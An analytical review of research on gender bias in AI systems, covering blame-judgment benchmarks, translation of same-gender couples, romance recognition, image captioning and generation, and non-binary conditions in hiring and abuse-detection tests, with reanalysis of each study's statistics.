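GAMA-Bench, which Si and colleagues published in June 2026, tests how models respond to people who have behaved badly. In each scenario, a narrator describes a conflict and typically asks whether their own reaction was reasonable. In one, the narrator keeps bees with a partner and has spent the money for the bees' winter sugar on something else. Several language models wrote the scenarios without genders, and other models rejected those that contained gender cues. The researchers then turned each of the 1,298 scenarios into a pair of prompts, one beginning "I am a man" and the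 other "I am a woman".

In the intimate conflicts, a male narrator has a girlfriend and a female narrator has a boyfriend, so changing the narrator's gender also changes the partner's. In the public conflicts, which involve coworkers or strangers, only the narrator's gender changes and the other person stays gender-neutral.

A judge model, Gemini 3 Pro, then recorded whether each response put the full blame on the narrator. The averages for the ten models are as follows.

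| Conflict | Male narrator | Female narrator | Signed gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intimate | 82.8% | 59.8% | +23.0 points |
| Public | 69.1% | 62.8% | +6.3 points |

Every model blamed men more than women in both settings. In intimate conflicts, the gap ranged from 7.5 points for Kimi 2.5, which fully blamed most narrators of either gender, to 37.4 points for Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro. The result does not seem to depend on the judge model. When the researchers replaced Gemini with GPT-5.4, the direction of the gap stayed the same in 117 of 120 comparisons across models, settings and metrics. Three human annotators compared 200 pairs of responses without knowing the narrator's gender. The majority agreed with the judge model in 76% to 83% of cases, depending on the metric.

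Gender gaps on other metrics shrank by different amounts between the two settings. Responses to men contained 3.3 more punitive words than responses to women in intimate conflicts and 1.2 more in public ones. The share of the text that lectured or accused the narrator was 14 points higher for men in intimate conflicts and 9 points higher in public ones. But the gap in how serious the response made the situation sound, on a scale from 1 to 5, fell from 0.40 to 0.04. In public conflicts, the models therefore treated the problem as almost equally serious for men and women but still lectured or accused men more.

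The public conflicts can be used to split the intimate gap into two parts only by assuming that the narrator's gender has the same effect in both settings. In the public prompts, only the narrator's gender changes, and it makes a difference of about 6 points. If it made the same difference in intimate conflicts, the remaining 17 of the 23 points would come from the partner's gender. Models would then blame a narrator more for mistreating a woman than for mistreating a man.

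That calculation assumes that the two sets of conflicts are otherwise alike, but they also differ in subject. The intimate ones involve controlling money, invading privacy, emotional blackmail, mild violence or interfering with a partner's career. The public ones include false accusations, stolen credit at work and disputes over emergency resources. A narrator's gender could matter more in a conflict about jealousy than in one about a parking space, even if the partner's gender has no effect.

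Si and colleagues explain the smaller gap in public conflicts in a similar way. They suggest that these conflicts give a model less material about insecurity, poor communication or repairing a relationship. Models use such material to explain women's behaviour sympathetically, so men and women get more similar responses when there is less of it. This explanation involves only the narrator's gender and the setting, and it fits the averages as well as one based on the partner.

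The results by type of conflict are also inconclusive. A model could reasonably see a man's violence against a woman as more dangerous, and violent conflicts did have the largest gaps in punitive words (4.2) and seriousness (0.49). But they had the smallest gap in full blame, at 19 points, compared with 26 for invasions of privacy. Concern about women's physical safety may partly explain why the partner's gender matters, but it can hardly explain all of the effect, because invading a partner's privacy need not involve physical danger.

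The model may also infer a gender for the gender-neutral person in the public conflicts. In one prompt, the narrator, who felt threatened by a coworker standing too close, offers to forget the matter if the coworker takes the whole weekend shift. The text refers to the coworker only as "they", but a model could still infer a man when the narrator is a woman, but not when the narrator is a man. The inferred gender would then change along with the narrator's, and the 6-point gap would include some effect of the other person's gender.

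Adding versions of the same intimate scenarios would answer the question better than comparing them with different scenarios. The original templates contain a placeholder for the partner, which the researchers could fill with "boyfriend" or "girlfriend" for narrators of either gender. With all four combinations, they could calculate the effects of the narrator's and the partner's gender separately. A version with "my partner" would come closer to the neutral wording of the public conflicts. The same-gender versions would show, for example, whether a man gets less blame for reading his boyfriend's messages than for reading his girlfriend's, although stereotypes about gay men could affect the answer.

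### Supporting characters who change gender

An earlier dataset also changes the second person's gender in only some of its stories. *Evaluating Gender Bias of LLMs in Making Morality Judgements* (Bajaj, Lei and colleagues, 2024) introduced GenMO, a set of 908 pairs of very short stories. The main character is a man in one version and a woman in the other, and a model has to judge whether that character's actions are moral. Some stories have no important second character, such as one about a person who drinks wine and talks to people at a party. In others, the supporting character's gender changes too. For example, Billy's first date with Beatrice becomes Jennifer's first date with Billy.

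The ten models gave different verdicts on the two versions in 6% to 24% of the pairs. In those pairs, the woman received the more favourable verdict 63% to 88% of the time. Bajaj and colleagues did not report separate rates for stories in which one person's gender changes and stories in which two people's genders change, so readers cannot tell whether changing the second person's gender made a difference.

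For seven of the ten models, verdicts differed more often in stories about romantic relationships than in stories about work or family. Claude 3 Sonnet's verdicts differed in 24% of the relationship stories, compared with 13% of all stories. This breakdown gives only a hint, because the second character's gender probably also changed most often in relationship stories. The comparison between intimate and public conflicts in GAMA-Bench has the same weakness. The overall rates are also probably higher than they would be for ordinary stories, because the researchers used a version of GPT-3.5 to select stories that seemed likely to reveal bias from a much larger collection.

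GenMO includes a same-gender comparison as a robustness check. Bajaj and colleagues took 100 stories about men and 100 about women and replaced the main character's name with another name of the same gender. GPT-3.5's verdict changed in 14% of the stories about men and 12% of those about women. When the gender changed, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave different verdicts in 24% of the pairs. Roughly half of those differences might therefore have nothing to do with gender, since swapping Andrew for Lily also changes the name.

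As in GENRES, the direction of the bias is better supported than its size. GPT-3.5 Turbo's verdicts differed in 218 pairs, favouring the woman in 149 and the man in 69. If reactions to individual names favour men and women equally often, subtracting 69 from 149 cancels them out. The resulting 80 pairs, or 8.8% of the dataset, are a better estimate of the model's tendency to favour women than the 24% that Bajaj and colleagues emphasise.

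Bajaj and colleagues also changed the gender of some supporting characters. When they changed only the main character's gender in the story about the first date, the couple became the same gender, and the models tended to base their explanations on the characters' apparent homosexuality. The researchers considered this unwarranted, so they changed both genders. That kept the story's meaning the same for a man and a woman, but it also removed from the dataset a clear sign that the other person's gender affects how a model judges the main character.

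## Tests of whether systems recognise same-gender pairs

Same-gender pairs help researchers interpret a gap between men and women in tests of blame or story roles. In tasks with a correct answer, these pairs can also expose mistakes that mixed-gender pairs would never show. For example, if a translation program turns a woman's wife into a man's wife, the translation is wrong regardless of how fairness is defined.

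Systems can fail to recognise same-gender couples because of heteronormative bias, which means treating different-gender couples as the default. A benchmark that contains only different-gender couples cannot detect this bias, because a system that assumes every couple is different-gender will always be correct on that point.

### Translating "her wife"

The Spanish sentence "La abogada besó a su esposa" means that a female lawyer kissed her wife. The noun "abogada" shows that the lawyer is a woman, while "su" can mean either "his" or "her". In English, "lawyer" has no gender, so the translation has to show her gender through the pronoun: "The lawyer kissed her wife". In an example from November 2023, Google Translate wrote "his wife" instead, which changes the lawyer into a man and the couple into a different-gender one.

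Stewart and Mihalcea (2024), in *Whose wife is it anyway?*, measured how often machine translation recognises same-gender couples. In Spanish, French and Italian, they combined 100 gendered occupation nouns with five sentence templates, such as "X met Y on a date", and six words for a partner, such as "boyfriend" and "wife", for up to 3,000 sentences per language. They translated the sentences into English with Google's, Amazon's and Microsoft's services, and counted a translation as correct if the pronoun matched the gender of the person with the occupation.

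The services were less accurate on same-gender sentences than on different-gender ones. Amazon's did best on same-gender sentences but chose the right pronoun in only 51% of them, compared with 100% of different-gender sentences.

Amazon's perfect score on different-gender sentences suggests that its 51% accuracy on same-gender ones comes from a shortcut, since a system that guessed would get about half of both kinds wrong. The correct rule is to match the pronoun to the occupation noun. The shortcut is to choose whichever pronoun makes the couple a man and a woman, so "his" before "wife" and "her" before "husband". This gives the wrong pronoun in every same-gender sentence but never in a different-gender one. Amazon's results are what a service would score if it followed the correct rule about half the time and the shortcut otherwise. A benchmark without same-gender couples would not have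 detected these errors, and Amazon would have received a perfect score.

Translation systems' tendency to use masculine words by default could produce "his wife", but it does not account for all the results. A default to "his" would give male couples the right pronoun every time, yet the services were slightly less accurate for male couples than for female ones. It would also have produced errors in sentences about women with husbands, where Amazon's service made none.

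Stewart and Mihalcea suggest that the systems favour fluent English over a faithful translation, because "his wife" is a likelier phrase than "her wife". Their regression, which predicts whether a same-gender sentence gets the right pronoun, fits this explanation well, and its strongest predictor is the word for the partner. For a French sentence about a woman in an average occupation, translated by Amazon's service, the coefficients imply an accuracy of 79% with "fiancée", 71% with "girlfriend" and 16% with "wife". "His wife" and "her husband" are stock phrases in English, and a system that has learned them may produce them even when the original sentence describes a same-gender couple.

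Accuracy on same-gender sentences also varied by occupation, from 15% for judges to 66% for athletes. Stewart and Mihalcea found lower accuracy in occupations with higher pay, older workers or more women. They had expected higher accuracy in occupations with more women. One explanation they offer is that models link traditionally female jobs such as secretary with traditional phrases such as "her husband".

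These three characteristics have fairly small effects. In the French example, the predicted figure of 79% falls to 75% when pay rises by one standard deviation, to 77% when age does, and to 73% when the share of women does. The difference between judges and athletes is 51 points, so other features of the words probably matter too. The employment figures also come from the United States, while the sentences are in French, Italian and Spanish.

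The test covers only translation into English, and it concerns grammatical gender, which need not match a person's identity. Its figures are for the services of 2023, and nobody appears to have published a repeat on current ones. The same kind of error can occur without translation. *ProText* reports that a GPT model rewrote an English text in which Eli Thompson cooks dinner for "the husband", and its version referred to "her husband", although the original did not give Eli's gender.

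### Recognising a romance in film dialogue

Texts do not always state that two people are a couple, so a model may have to infer it from what they say to each other. *On the Influence of Gender and Race in Romantic Relationship Prediction* (Sancheti, An and Rudinger, 2024) tested this inference with conversations from film scripts. The model chose from 13 relationship types, three of which (lovers, spouses and courting couples) counted as romantic. The researchers changed only the speakers' names and measured recall, the share of actual romances that the model labelled romantic.

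For this part of the study, the researchers used 271 conversations without obvious clues to the speakers' gender, such as "sir" or "father". They collected about 30 first names for each of four groups (Asian, Black, Hispanic and White) and tested each conversation with every pair of names from the same group. They also sorted the names into ten bins by the percentage of people with that name who were assigned female at birth. The bins run from male names through gender-neutral ones to female names, so the results show how recall changes as a name becomes more clearly gendered.

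They also replaced both names with "X" and "Y" to test how well each model could identify romances from the conversation alone. In this anonymised baseline, recall was 0.689 for Llama2-7B, 0.302 for the larger Llama2-13B and 0.203 for Mistral-7B. The published scores imply that 212 of the 271 conversations were romances and that the models found 146, 64 and 43 of them, respectively.

When Sancheti and colleagues added names to the conversations, Llama2-7B recognised fewer romances between two men or two women than between a man and a woman. The other two models showed similar trends. Llama2-7B's recall was also lower for two men than for two women, which could mean a stronger bias against male couples or a general association between women and romance. To investigate, the researchers named one speaker and left the other as "X". Recall was higher with a female name than with a male one. That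 fits the association with women, but it would also fit a bias against male couples if the model implicitly accounts for both possible genders of "X".

The results for different groups of names suggest that recall depends on the gender the model associates with each name. A simple classifier, trained on Llama2-7B's internal representations of the names, identified the gender of White names with 99.9% accuracy, Black names with 96.4% and Hispanic names with 80.5%. For Asian names its accuracy was 53.3%, no better than always guessing the more common gender. The gap in recall between two female names and a mixed pair was also smaller for Asian and Hispanic names, whose representations distinguish gender less clearly, than for White and Black ones.

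Models can also miss different-gender couples this way. In a separate comparison of racial groups using all 327 conversations in the study, Llama2-7B's recall was lowest, at 0.68, when both names were Asian. Sancheti and colleagues suggest that the model failed to identify one speaker as a man and the other as a woman, so the pair did not match the man-woman pattern it associates with couples.

It is less clear whether Llama2-7B was recognising romances at all. Its precision, the share of its romantic labels that were correct, was between 0.78 and 0.84 for all combinations of names. Sancheti and colleagues take this to mean that its romantic labels were accurate whatever the speakers' genders, but a model that called every conversation romantic would have a precision of 0.78, because 212 of the 271 conversations were romances. With anonymous speakers, Llama2-7B applied the label to 69% of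 the romances and about 63% of the other conversations. The names clearly changed its answers, since nothing else in the conversation changed, but they mostly affected how readily it used the word "romantic" and had only a small effect on how well it told couples from other pairs.

A larger limitation is that none of the original romances was between two people of the same gender, so every same-gender couple in the test speaks lines that a scriptwriter wrote for a man and a woman. Sancheti and colleagues partly addressed this by swapping the two speakers' genders. Recall changed little, so a mismatch between a male name and lines written for a woman doesn't seem to explain the result. Testing how well a model recognises a romance from the way two men or two women actually talk to each other would still require dialogue written about such couples.

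Frequency could partly justify lower recall for same-gender couples when a conversation is ambiguous. Most couples consist of a man and a woman, so romance is a less likely explanation for an ambiguous conversation between two men than for one between a man and a woman. A model that used this information might make fewer mistakes overall, but this doesn't justify missing a romance that the conversation makes plain. A lower average error rate can also hide harm to same-gender couples. Sancheti and colleagues imagine an advertising system that offers cheap home loans to married couples it identifies from social media. Same-gender couples whom the system misses would not get the offer, which is an allocational harm. The frequency argument doesn't apply to translation, because the Spanish sentence states both people's genders.

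### Working out who is the doctor in a picture

Same-gender pairs are the easier case in VisoGender, the image benchmark that Hall and colleagues published in 2023. Each of its 460 photographs shows two people, one who works in one of 23 occupations and another such as a patient or client. Every occupation has five photographs of each of the four gender combinations, for a total of 115 per combination. Given a photograph of a doctor with a patient, for example, a model has to choose between "the doctor and his patient" and "the doctor and her patient". The correct pronoun depends on how annotators perceived the doctor's gender, since the researchers could not ask the people in the photographs.

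If both people in a picture look like women, "her" is right for the doctor even if the model mistakes the patient for the doctor. The model only has to recognise gender presentation. If one looks like a man and the other like a woman, it must also identify the doctor. Comparing the two conditions separates these skills. If a model failed a test with only mixed-gender pictures, a researcher could not tell whether it had misjudged someone's gender or confused the roles.

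CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption fits a picture, was right for 79% of the same-gender pictures and 36% of the different-gender ones. BLIP-2, which generates captions, scored 93% and 60%. Both were right for 92% of pictures of one person, so most of the difficulty with different-gender pairs seems to be in telling who has which role. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because the photographs came from image searches and are not edited copies of each other. Pictures of male and female doctors with patients may also differ in other ways, such as who stands closer to the camera.

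CLIP's 36% is well below the 50% that guessing would give. With two people of different genders and two possible pronouns, every wrong answer is the other person's pronoun, so CLIP matched the pronoun to the patient or client in 64% of these pictures. A few lines of algebra show how much each person's gender affects the choice. Let S be the accuracy for same-gender pairs and D the accuracy for different-gender pairs, in per cent. If men and women are equally common in each condition, then

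Effect of the professional's gender = S + D − 100

Effect of the other person's gender = S − D

Each effect is how many percentage points more often the system chooses "her" when that person is a woman instead of a man. A perfect system would have effects of 100 and 0. The same formulas work for translation, where the person with the occupation is the professional and the partner is the other person. The table also includes GIT, a second captioning model that Hall and colleagues tested.

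| System | Same-gender accuracy | Different-gender accuracy | Effect of the professional | Effect of the other person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (pictures) | 79% | 36% | 15 | 43 |
| BLIP-2 (pictures) | 93% | 60% | 53 | 33 |
| GIT (pictures) | 97% | 48% | 45 | 49 |
| Amazon's service (translation) | 51% | 100% | 51 | −49 |

The other person's gender affected CLIP's results almost three times as much as the professional's, although it should have had no effect. BLIP-2 gave more weight to the professional's gender. GIT recognised gender best of the three in same-gender pictures, but its accuracy was close to chance in mixed-gender ones.

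The last column shows why the results for pictures and translation are opposite. A woman standing next to the doctor makes an image model more likely to write "her", because the model confuses the two people. A wife in the Spanish sentence makes the translation service less likely to write "her", because the service associates wives with husbands. The first mistake gives the right answer when both people have the same gender, and the second when they don't. A benchmark needs both kinds of pair because its designer cannot know which mistake a system will make.

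The people in VisoGender's same-gender pictures have professional relationships, so a model can do the task without being able to recognise two women as a couple. High accuracy on these pictures is therefore no evidence that a model is free of heteronormative bias. Photographs of spouses, with captions such as "the doctor and her wife", would test for that bias more directly.

Later work has tested newer models on VisoGender, but its main results do not repeat the comparison between same-gender and different-gender pairs. In *debiaSAE* (2024), most of the models tested were nearly perfect on pictures of one person and about 80% accurate on pictures of two, while Gemini 1.5 Flash did worse than chance on pictures of two. An average of 80% could mean 80% in both conditions, or 100% for same-gender pairs and 60% for different-gender ones, so it does not show whether the other person's gender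 affects accuracy.

*Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning* (Xiang, Nakashima and Garcia, 2026) compared six models' error rates for men and women. On pictures of two people, MiniCPM-o 2.6's error rate was 45 points higher when the professional was a woman, and Phi-3.5-vision's was 36 points higher when the professional was a man. For InternVL3.5 and Qwen3-VL, the difference was less than four points in either direction. A smaller gap is an improvement in one respect, but a model can have similar error rates for male and female doctors and still confuse them with their patients. For example, a model that was always right about same-gender pairs and guessed at random on mixed ones would have no gap between men and women.

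The study also found that examples in the prompt can change the result. When the prompt included eight captioned pictures in which the professional was a woman, all six models' errors on two-person pictures shifted towards male professionals. A gap measured without examples may therefore differ when a user supplies some.

### Asking an image generator for a couple

In *Exclusive Flux*, Vonderhaar, Taylor and colleagues (2025) tested Fluxmania V, a version of the image generator Flux available on the sharing site CivitAI. They used prompts with no single correct answer, such as "a romantic couple", and prompts with one, such as "a same-sex couple". They generated 160 pictures for each prompt and classified the people in them by appearance. The table gives results for seven descriptions of the couple.

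| Description in the prompt | Man and woman | Two women | Two men |
|---|---|---|---|
| "romantic couple" | 96.9% | 3.1% | 0% |
| "romantic same-sex couple" | 82.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| "romantic queer couple" | 57.5% | 0.6% | 35.6% |
| "romantic gay couple" | 17.5% | 0% | 79.4% |
| "romantic lesbian couple" | 24.4% | 74.4% | 0% |
| "two male-presenting people" | 48.1% | 0.6% | 48.8% |
| "two female-presenting people" | 23.8% | 74.4% | 0% |

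The remaining pictures included someone whom the researchers classified as non-binary-presenting, or did not show exactly two people.

Nobody can say exactly what share of "romantic couples" should be of the same gender, and Vonderhaar and colleagues argue only that it should be above zero. For that prompt, the generator drew some pairs of women but no pairs of men. The other prompts can be scored without deciding on a correct share. For "same-sex couple", the generator wrongly drew a man and a woman in 132 of 160 pictures.

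The generator could draw two men, as the result for "gay couple" shows, so the failure lies in how it interprets the words. A benchmark's result therefore depends on its wording. Testing only "gay couple" would show the generator drawing a man and a woman 17.5% of the time, while testing only "same-sex couple" would show 82.5%. Wording also matters to users, since the more formal terms work worst. "Same-gender couple" produced a man and a woman in 92.5% of pictures. Vonderhaar and colleagues point out that people who already know the community's vocabulary are the most likely to get what they asked for.

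Adding context helped less than naming the couple. Of the 15 variations of place, nationality, age and family, only a Pride parade brought the share of man-woman pairs below 88%, and it was still 75%.

The generator also drew men partly or fully nude more often in male couples (54.4% of the men across the two experiments) than in different-gender couples (14.7%). The prompt with "same-sex" produced mostly pornographic pictures of men with women. Some of this may be specific to Fluxmania V, an adapted version of Flux, because adaptation can change both what an image generator draws and how it processes prompts. The researchers attribute their results to Flux, but they would need to run the same prompts on the original model to establish that.

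Many products use a language model to rewrite the user's prompt before it reaches the image generator, which can change who appears in the image. *Using LLMs as prompt modifier to avoid biases in AI image generators* (2025) compared several language models used this way. For a prompt requesting a happy couple, ChatGPT's rewrites made half of the couples same-sex, while Claude's varied ethnicity and age instead. There were too few images to estimate reliably how often ChatGPT's rewrites would produce same-sex couples. Still, the result shows that testing the generator alone may not predict what users of the whole product see.

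A test that scores only finished pictures would also miss refusals. In *Un-Straightening Generative AI*, Taylor, DeVrio and colleagues (2025) studied how queer artists use and criticise these systems. One participant asked OpenAI's DALL-E 3 for images of "intimacy" 24 times, and its moderation system refused five times. The artist laid the results over a photograph of two men kissing at a protest and left gaps where the refusals were. The artwork had no comparison prompt, so it cannot show that the system blocks same-gender couples more often than others. Researchers could test this by sending matched requests for all three kinds of couple and counting the refusals for each.

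### Love stories from newer language models

Language models also treat couples specified in the prompt differently from couples they have to invent. Rios-Sialer (2026), in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a love story about a nurse. When the prompt didn't mention gender, the model usually wrote about a female nurse in a relationship with a man. Fixing the opening words to make the nurse female made little difference to the kind of couple in the story, but making the nurse male led to more same-sex relationships. In some stories that opened with the nurse and "his partner", the model later made the nurse a woman.

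The same-sex couples appeared mainly when a man had a job that people associate with women, so the increase is not necessarily an improvement. Rios-Sialer concludes that the model links same-sex relationships with male nurses in particular. Love stories about male engineers or builders would show whether the link depends on the occupation or applies to men in general. Claude 3.5 Haiku is several generations old, so the result doesn't show how current models behave.

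Lai (2026), in *Safe but scripted*, used newer models and stated the couple's genders in the prompt. Each of ten prompts about everyday romance had three versions, with two men, two women, or a man and a woman. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Llama 4 and DeepSeek-V3 each responded to every version, producing 120 stories in total. Lai first looked for open bias, such as a model treating a same-gender relationship as something less than a romance, and found none.

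This does not contradict the results from film dialogue, where the model had to infer the romance. It suggests that these four models accept a same-gender couple when the user asks for one. Lai's prompts did not test whether the models would also recognise such a couple from an ambiguous conversation.

Lai found a different stock plot for each kind of couple. Stories about two women presented the relationship as an emotional refuge, stories about two men were about building a future together, and stories about a man and a woman followed a traditional pattern. None of these plots is insulting, so a benchmark that tests for hostile language or denial of the relationship would pass all of them. A benchmark with only mixed-gender couples would elicit only the traditional plot, with nothing to compare it with.

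The evidence for the three plots is weaker than that for the translation errors. It comes from one researcher's qualitative analysis, with a single story for each combination of model, prompt and couple. A stricter test would remove the names and pronouns from the stories and ask readers who had not seen the prompts to guess which kind of couple each was about. If they guessed correctly much more than a third of the time, the plots would be distinct enough for other people to recognise.

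## Experiments that add a neutral or non-binary condition

A benchmark with same-gender pairs still includes only men and women. Some researchers have added a third condition, such as a job applicant who uses "they/them" or a sentence about a "spouse" instead of a husband or wife. This condition can show which group a male-female gap comes from, and its score can differ from the other two even when men and women score the same. But researchers signal it in four ways that have different meanings, so a result from one study may not apply to another.

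### Four signals with different meanings

Suppose a researcher asks a model whether a landlord should accept a tenant. The researcher can refer to the tenant as "they", use a neutral name such as Jordan, leave out every clue to gender, or describe the tenant as non-binary.

| Signal | Whom it can refer to | What a test with it can measure |
|---|---|---|
| "They" | A non-binary person, someone whose gender the writer has not mentioned, or several people | How a model handles the pronoun |
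| A neutral name | A man, a woman or a non-binary person | What a model does when the name is a weak clue to gender |
| No clue to gender | Anyone | What a model does by default |
| The word "non-binary" | Someone whose gender is not exclusively male or female | How a model treats a person described in this way |

Only the word "non-binary" specifies the tenant's gender. Pronouns listed after a name, as in "Jordan (they/them)", are a stronger clue than "they" in the middle of a sentence, because they show which pronouns Jordan wants people to use. But some men and women use "they", and some non-binary people use "she" or "he".

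Describing a tenant as "non-binary" makes gender an explicit topic, whereas a name such as John only implies it. A model may answer more cautiously or more generously just because the prompt mentions gender, so a fair comparison also has to state that the other tenants are men or women.

### Neutral words in abuse detection

In *Measuring Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing*, Sobhani, Sengupta and Delany (2023) trained classifiers to detect abusive tweets, using three existing collections of tweets that contained little or no gender-neutral language. They added some with a program that rewrites, for example, "she is an actress" as "they are an actor". They rewrote 60% of the tweets that could be made neutral and left the rest unchanged so that the collections would still contain gendered words. The rewritten tweets made up 2% to 4% of each class.

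The test sentences came from templates filled with sets of three matching words, such as "woman", "man" and "adult", or "wife", "husband" and "spouse". Some of the neutral words are rare, such as "pibling" for an aunt or uncle. The templates produced 1,002 sentences for each group, half of them abusive.

Two of their measures can be read as probabilities. The harmless-sentence score for women is the chance that the classifier rates an abusive sentence about someone from the other two groups as more abusive than a harmless sentence about a woman, such as "You are a kind woman". Guessing gives 0.5, and a low score means that the classifier tends to mistake harmless sentences about women for abuse. The abusive-sentence score compares abusive sentences about women with harmless sentences about the other groups, so a low score means that the classifier tends to miss abuse of women.

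| Training tweets | Score | Women | Men | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate Speech | Harmless sentences | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Hate Speech | Abusive sentences | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| HateSpeech & Offensive | Harmless sentences | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| HateSpeech & Offensive | Abusive sentences | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Abusive Tweets | Harmless sentences | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Abusive Tweets | Abusive sentences | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.96 |

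A comparison of only men and women would have shown a large gap in the first two collections, but not which group was unusual. The neutral scores are within 0.02 of the men's, so the women's sentences are the unusual ones.

One possible reason is the training data. Of the 5,355 abusive tweets in Hate Speech, 3,383 are labelled "sexist", and Sobhani and colleagues note that words such as "women" often appear in sexist comments in these datasets. A classifier can learn to treat such words as signs of abuse. "Man" and "adult" would then get similar results because neither has that association, not because the classifier treats "adult" as male.

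Sobhani and colleagues also consider whether the neutral words have male associations. Of the 13 words they checked in the word vectors their classifiers use, ten leaned male, most strongly "child" and "parent", while "they" and "them" leaned slightly female. If male associations explain the results, the results for sentences with "parent" should be closer to the male results than those for sentences with "they" are. The researchers could test this by reporting errors for each word.

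The neutral condition also revealed differences that a male-female comparison would not have shown. On HateSpeech & Offensive, the classifier separated abusive from harmless sentences equally well for women and men (0.89) but less well for neutral sentences (0.84). On Abusive Tweets, another measure of how far a group's abuse scores shift relative to those of the other groups, ideally zero, was −0.03 for women, −0.05 for men and +0.07 for neutral wording in abusive sentences. The study's summary that neutral text behaves like male text therefore fits two of the three collections better than the third.

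The classifiers were also weak, catching only 37% to 48% of the abusive test sentences. The researchers did not check whether the labels were still correct after the tweets were rewritten. An insult that relies on a stereotype about women may no longer be abusive once the program has made it gender-neutral.

### Leaving gender out of the prompt

Kumar, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Shapes Gender Bias in Persona-Conditioned LLM Narratives Across English and Hindi*, had six models write short texts, such as lesson plans, in the role of a worker in India. The prompt described the worker as male or female or, in the neutral condition, gave no gender. Most prompts also gave the worker a personality trait. The researchers scored each text by whether its wording was closer to male stereotypes, such as "assertive", or to female ones, such as "nurturing".

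Texts by male characters leaned more towards male stereotypes than the neutral texts did, and texts by female characters leaned more towards female ones. The shift was larger for male characters. Comparing only male and female texts could not have shown this difference, but the neutral condition may not have measured it correctly.

The neutral prompts never included a personality trait, while 18 of every 19 prompts with a stated gender did. Adding a trait tended to make texts more stereotypically male. Suppose that stating a gender raises the score by 2 points for men and lowers it by 2 for women, and that adding a trait raises it by 1. If the analysis includes all the texts, those from male prompts will average about 3 points above neutral and those from female prompts about 1 point below, even though stating either gender has an effect of the same size. Kumar and colleagues could avoid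 this problem by using only the texts from prompts without a trait, which they have for all three conditions.

The study's neutral prompt may also not be equally neutral in Hindi and English. Hindi marks gender in verb and adjective endings, so a model writing in the first person may have to use a gendered form even when the prompt doesn't specify a gender.

### Decisions about visas, loans and tenants

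Anthropic's *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (2023), by Tamkin and colleagues, was an early test of high-stakes decisions that included non-binary people. The researchers wrote prompts for 70 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to issue a work visa or grant press credentials. They varied the person's age, race and gender to create 9,450 prompts, which they gave to Claude 2.0.

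The model favoured both women and non-binary people over men. This makes men look like the exception, whereas the male-female gap alone could have suggested special treatment for women. The study would also have needed people of unstated gender to show whether the model penalised men or favoured the other two groups.

Some of Tamkin and colleagues' prompts stated the person's gender, and others implied it through a name and pronouns. The advantage for non-binary people was larger when the prompt used the word "non-binary". The model may not have recognised the person as non-binary from a name and pronouns, or the word itself may have made its answers more favourable. In either case, the size of the advantage depends on how the prompt conveys gender as well as on the person's gender.

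Pikuliak (2025) repeated the questions on 12 newer models in *GenderBench*, a collection of gender-bias tests. Each model's score is the largest difference in approval rates between any two genders, on a scale from 0 to 1. Scores ranged from 0.01 for several models, including GPT-4o, to 0.08 for Llama 3.1 8B. These gaps are small, and the published scores do not show which two genders differed most. To find out whom the models favoured, Pikuliak compared only men with women and found a slight advantage for women. These results therefore do not show whether newer models still favour non-binary people.

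### Pronouns on a résumé

Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, changed only the pronouns on a job application, adding "(he/him)", "(she/her)" or "(they/them)" to each of 25 gender-neutral names, such as Jordan and Casey. Because all three groups share the same names, differences between them cannot come from how a model responds to an unusual name. A separate experiment used typical male and female names without pronouns.

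The researchers told the model that it was a hiring manager looking for the most qualified candidates. They then asked it one of three questions: how qualified the candidate was from 1 to 10, whether to hire them for one of a limited number of places, or how much to pay them. They used 120 real résumés, five from each of 24 fields. The pronoun experiment produced 3,000 answers per pronoun for each question. The researchers also tried asking the model to give its reasons, to be fair, or to do both. Most models answered about 180,000 prompts in total.

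Across all the models, women were 14.46% more likely to get the job than men with the same résumé. Non-binary candidates had no consistent advantage or disadvantage compared with men. However, Gerszberg and colleagues found that the models generally rated non-binary candidates as more qualified than both men and women.

Their published p-values make the pattern clearer. Seven models and four prompts give 28 tests for each pair of pronouns, and about one or two of these would be significant by chance even if the pronouns had no effect on the models' output.

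| Comparison | Qualification tests with p < 0.05 | Pay tests with p < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Men and women | 15 of 28 | 17 of 28 |
| Men and non-binary candidates | 21 of 28 | 15 of 28 |
| Women and non-binary candidates | 1 of 28 | 16 of 28 |

The models gave men clearly lower qualification ratings than women and non-binary candidates, whose ratings were close. The slightly higher ratings for non-binary candidates are therefore weak evidence that the models favored them over women. A study of only men and women would have found that the models rate women higher than men, but it would not have shown that "(they/them)" has much the same effect as "(she/her)".

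Most of the models offered women lower pay than men, even though they rated women as more qualified. Llama 2 7B and Mistral also offered non-binary candidates less than men, while GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 13B offered them more. Under all four prompts, GPT-3.5's offers to women differed significantly from its offers to both other groups, but its offers to men and non-binary candidates did not differ significantly from each other. Non-binary candidates therefore resembled women on one question and men on another, and no simple rule can predict their results from the male-female gap.

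Gerszberg and colleagues suggest that the models may not have fully understood "they/them" on a résumé. In the pay results, at least some models responded differently to "(they/them)" than to either of the other labels, but a model can react to a label without understanding it. Asking each model to write a sentence about the candidate would show whether it could use the pronoun correctly.

The doubt may also apply less to newer models. The study is based on a 2024 thesis and covers Mistral 7B, Gemini 1.0 Pro, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 Turbo and three versions of Llama 2. On the *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)*, Claude 4 scored 0.80 and GPT-4o scored 0.76 for recognising diverse pronouns, compared with 0.27 for the much older GPT-2.

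Another problem is the study's overall bias score, which subtracts each p-value from 1 and averages the results for all pairs of groups. When two groups do not differ, p-values are spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1, so a perfectly fair model would score about 0.5, rather than close to zero as Gerszberg and colleagues expect. They used this score to judge whether asking the model to give reasons or be fair reduced bias, and concluded that neither did so reliably, but some of the rises and falls they observed could be chance.

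### How much of a benchmark covers non-binary people

GenderBench contains 14 tests with 60,469 prompts. The five tests that include non-binary people contain 22,521 of those prompts (37%). The share of prompts about non-binary people is lower, because the same tests also cover men and women. Pikuliak acknowledges that the coverage of non-binary people is less complete.

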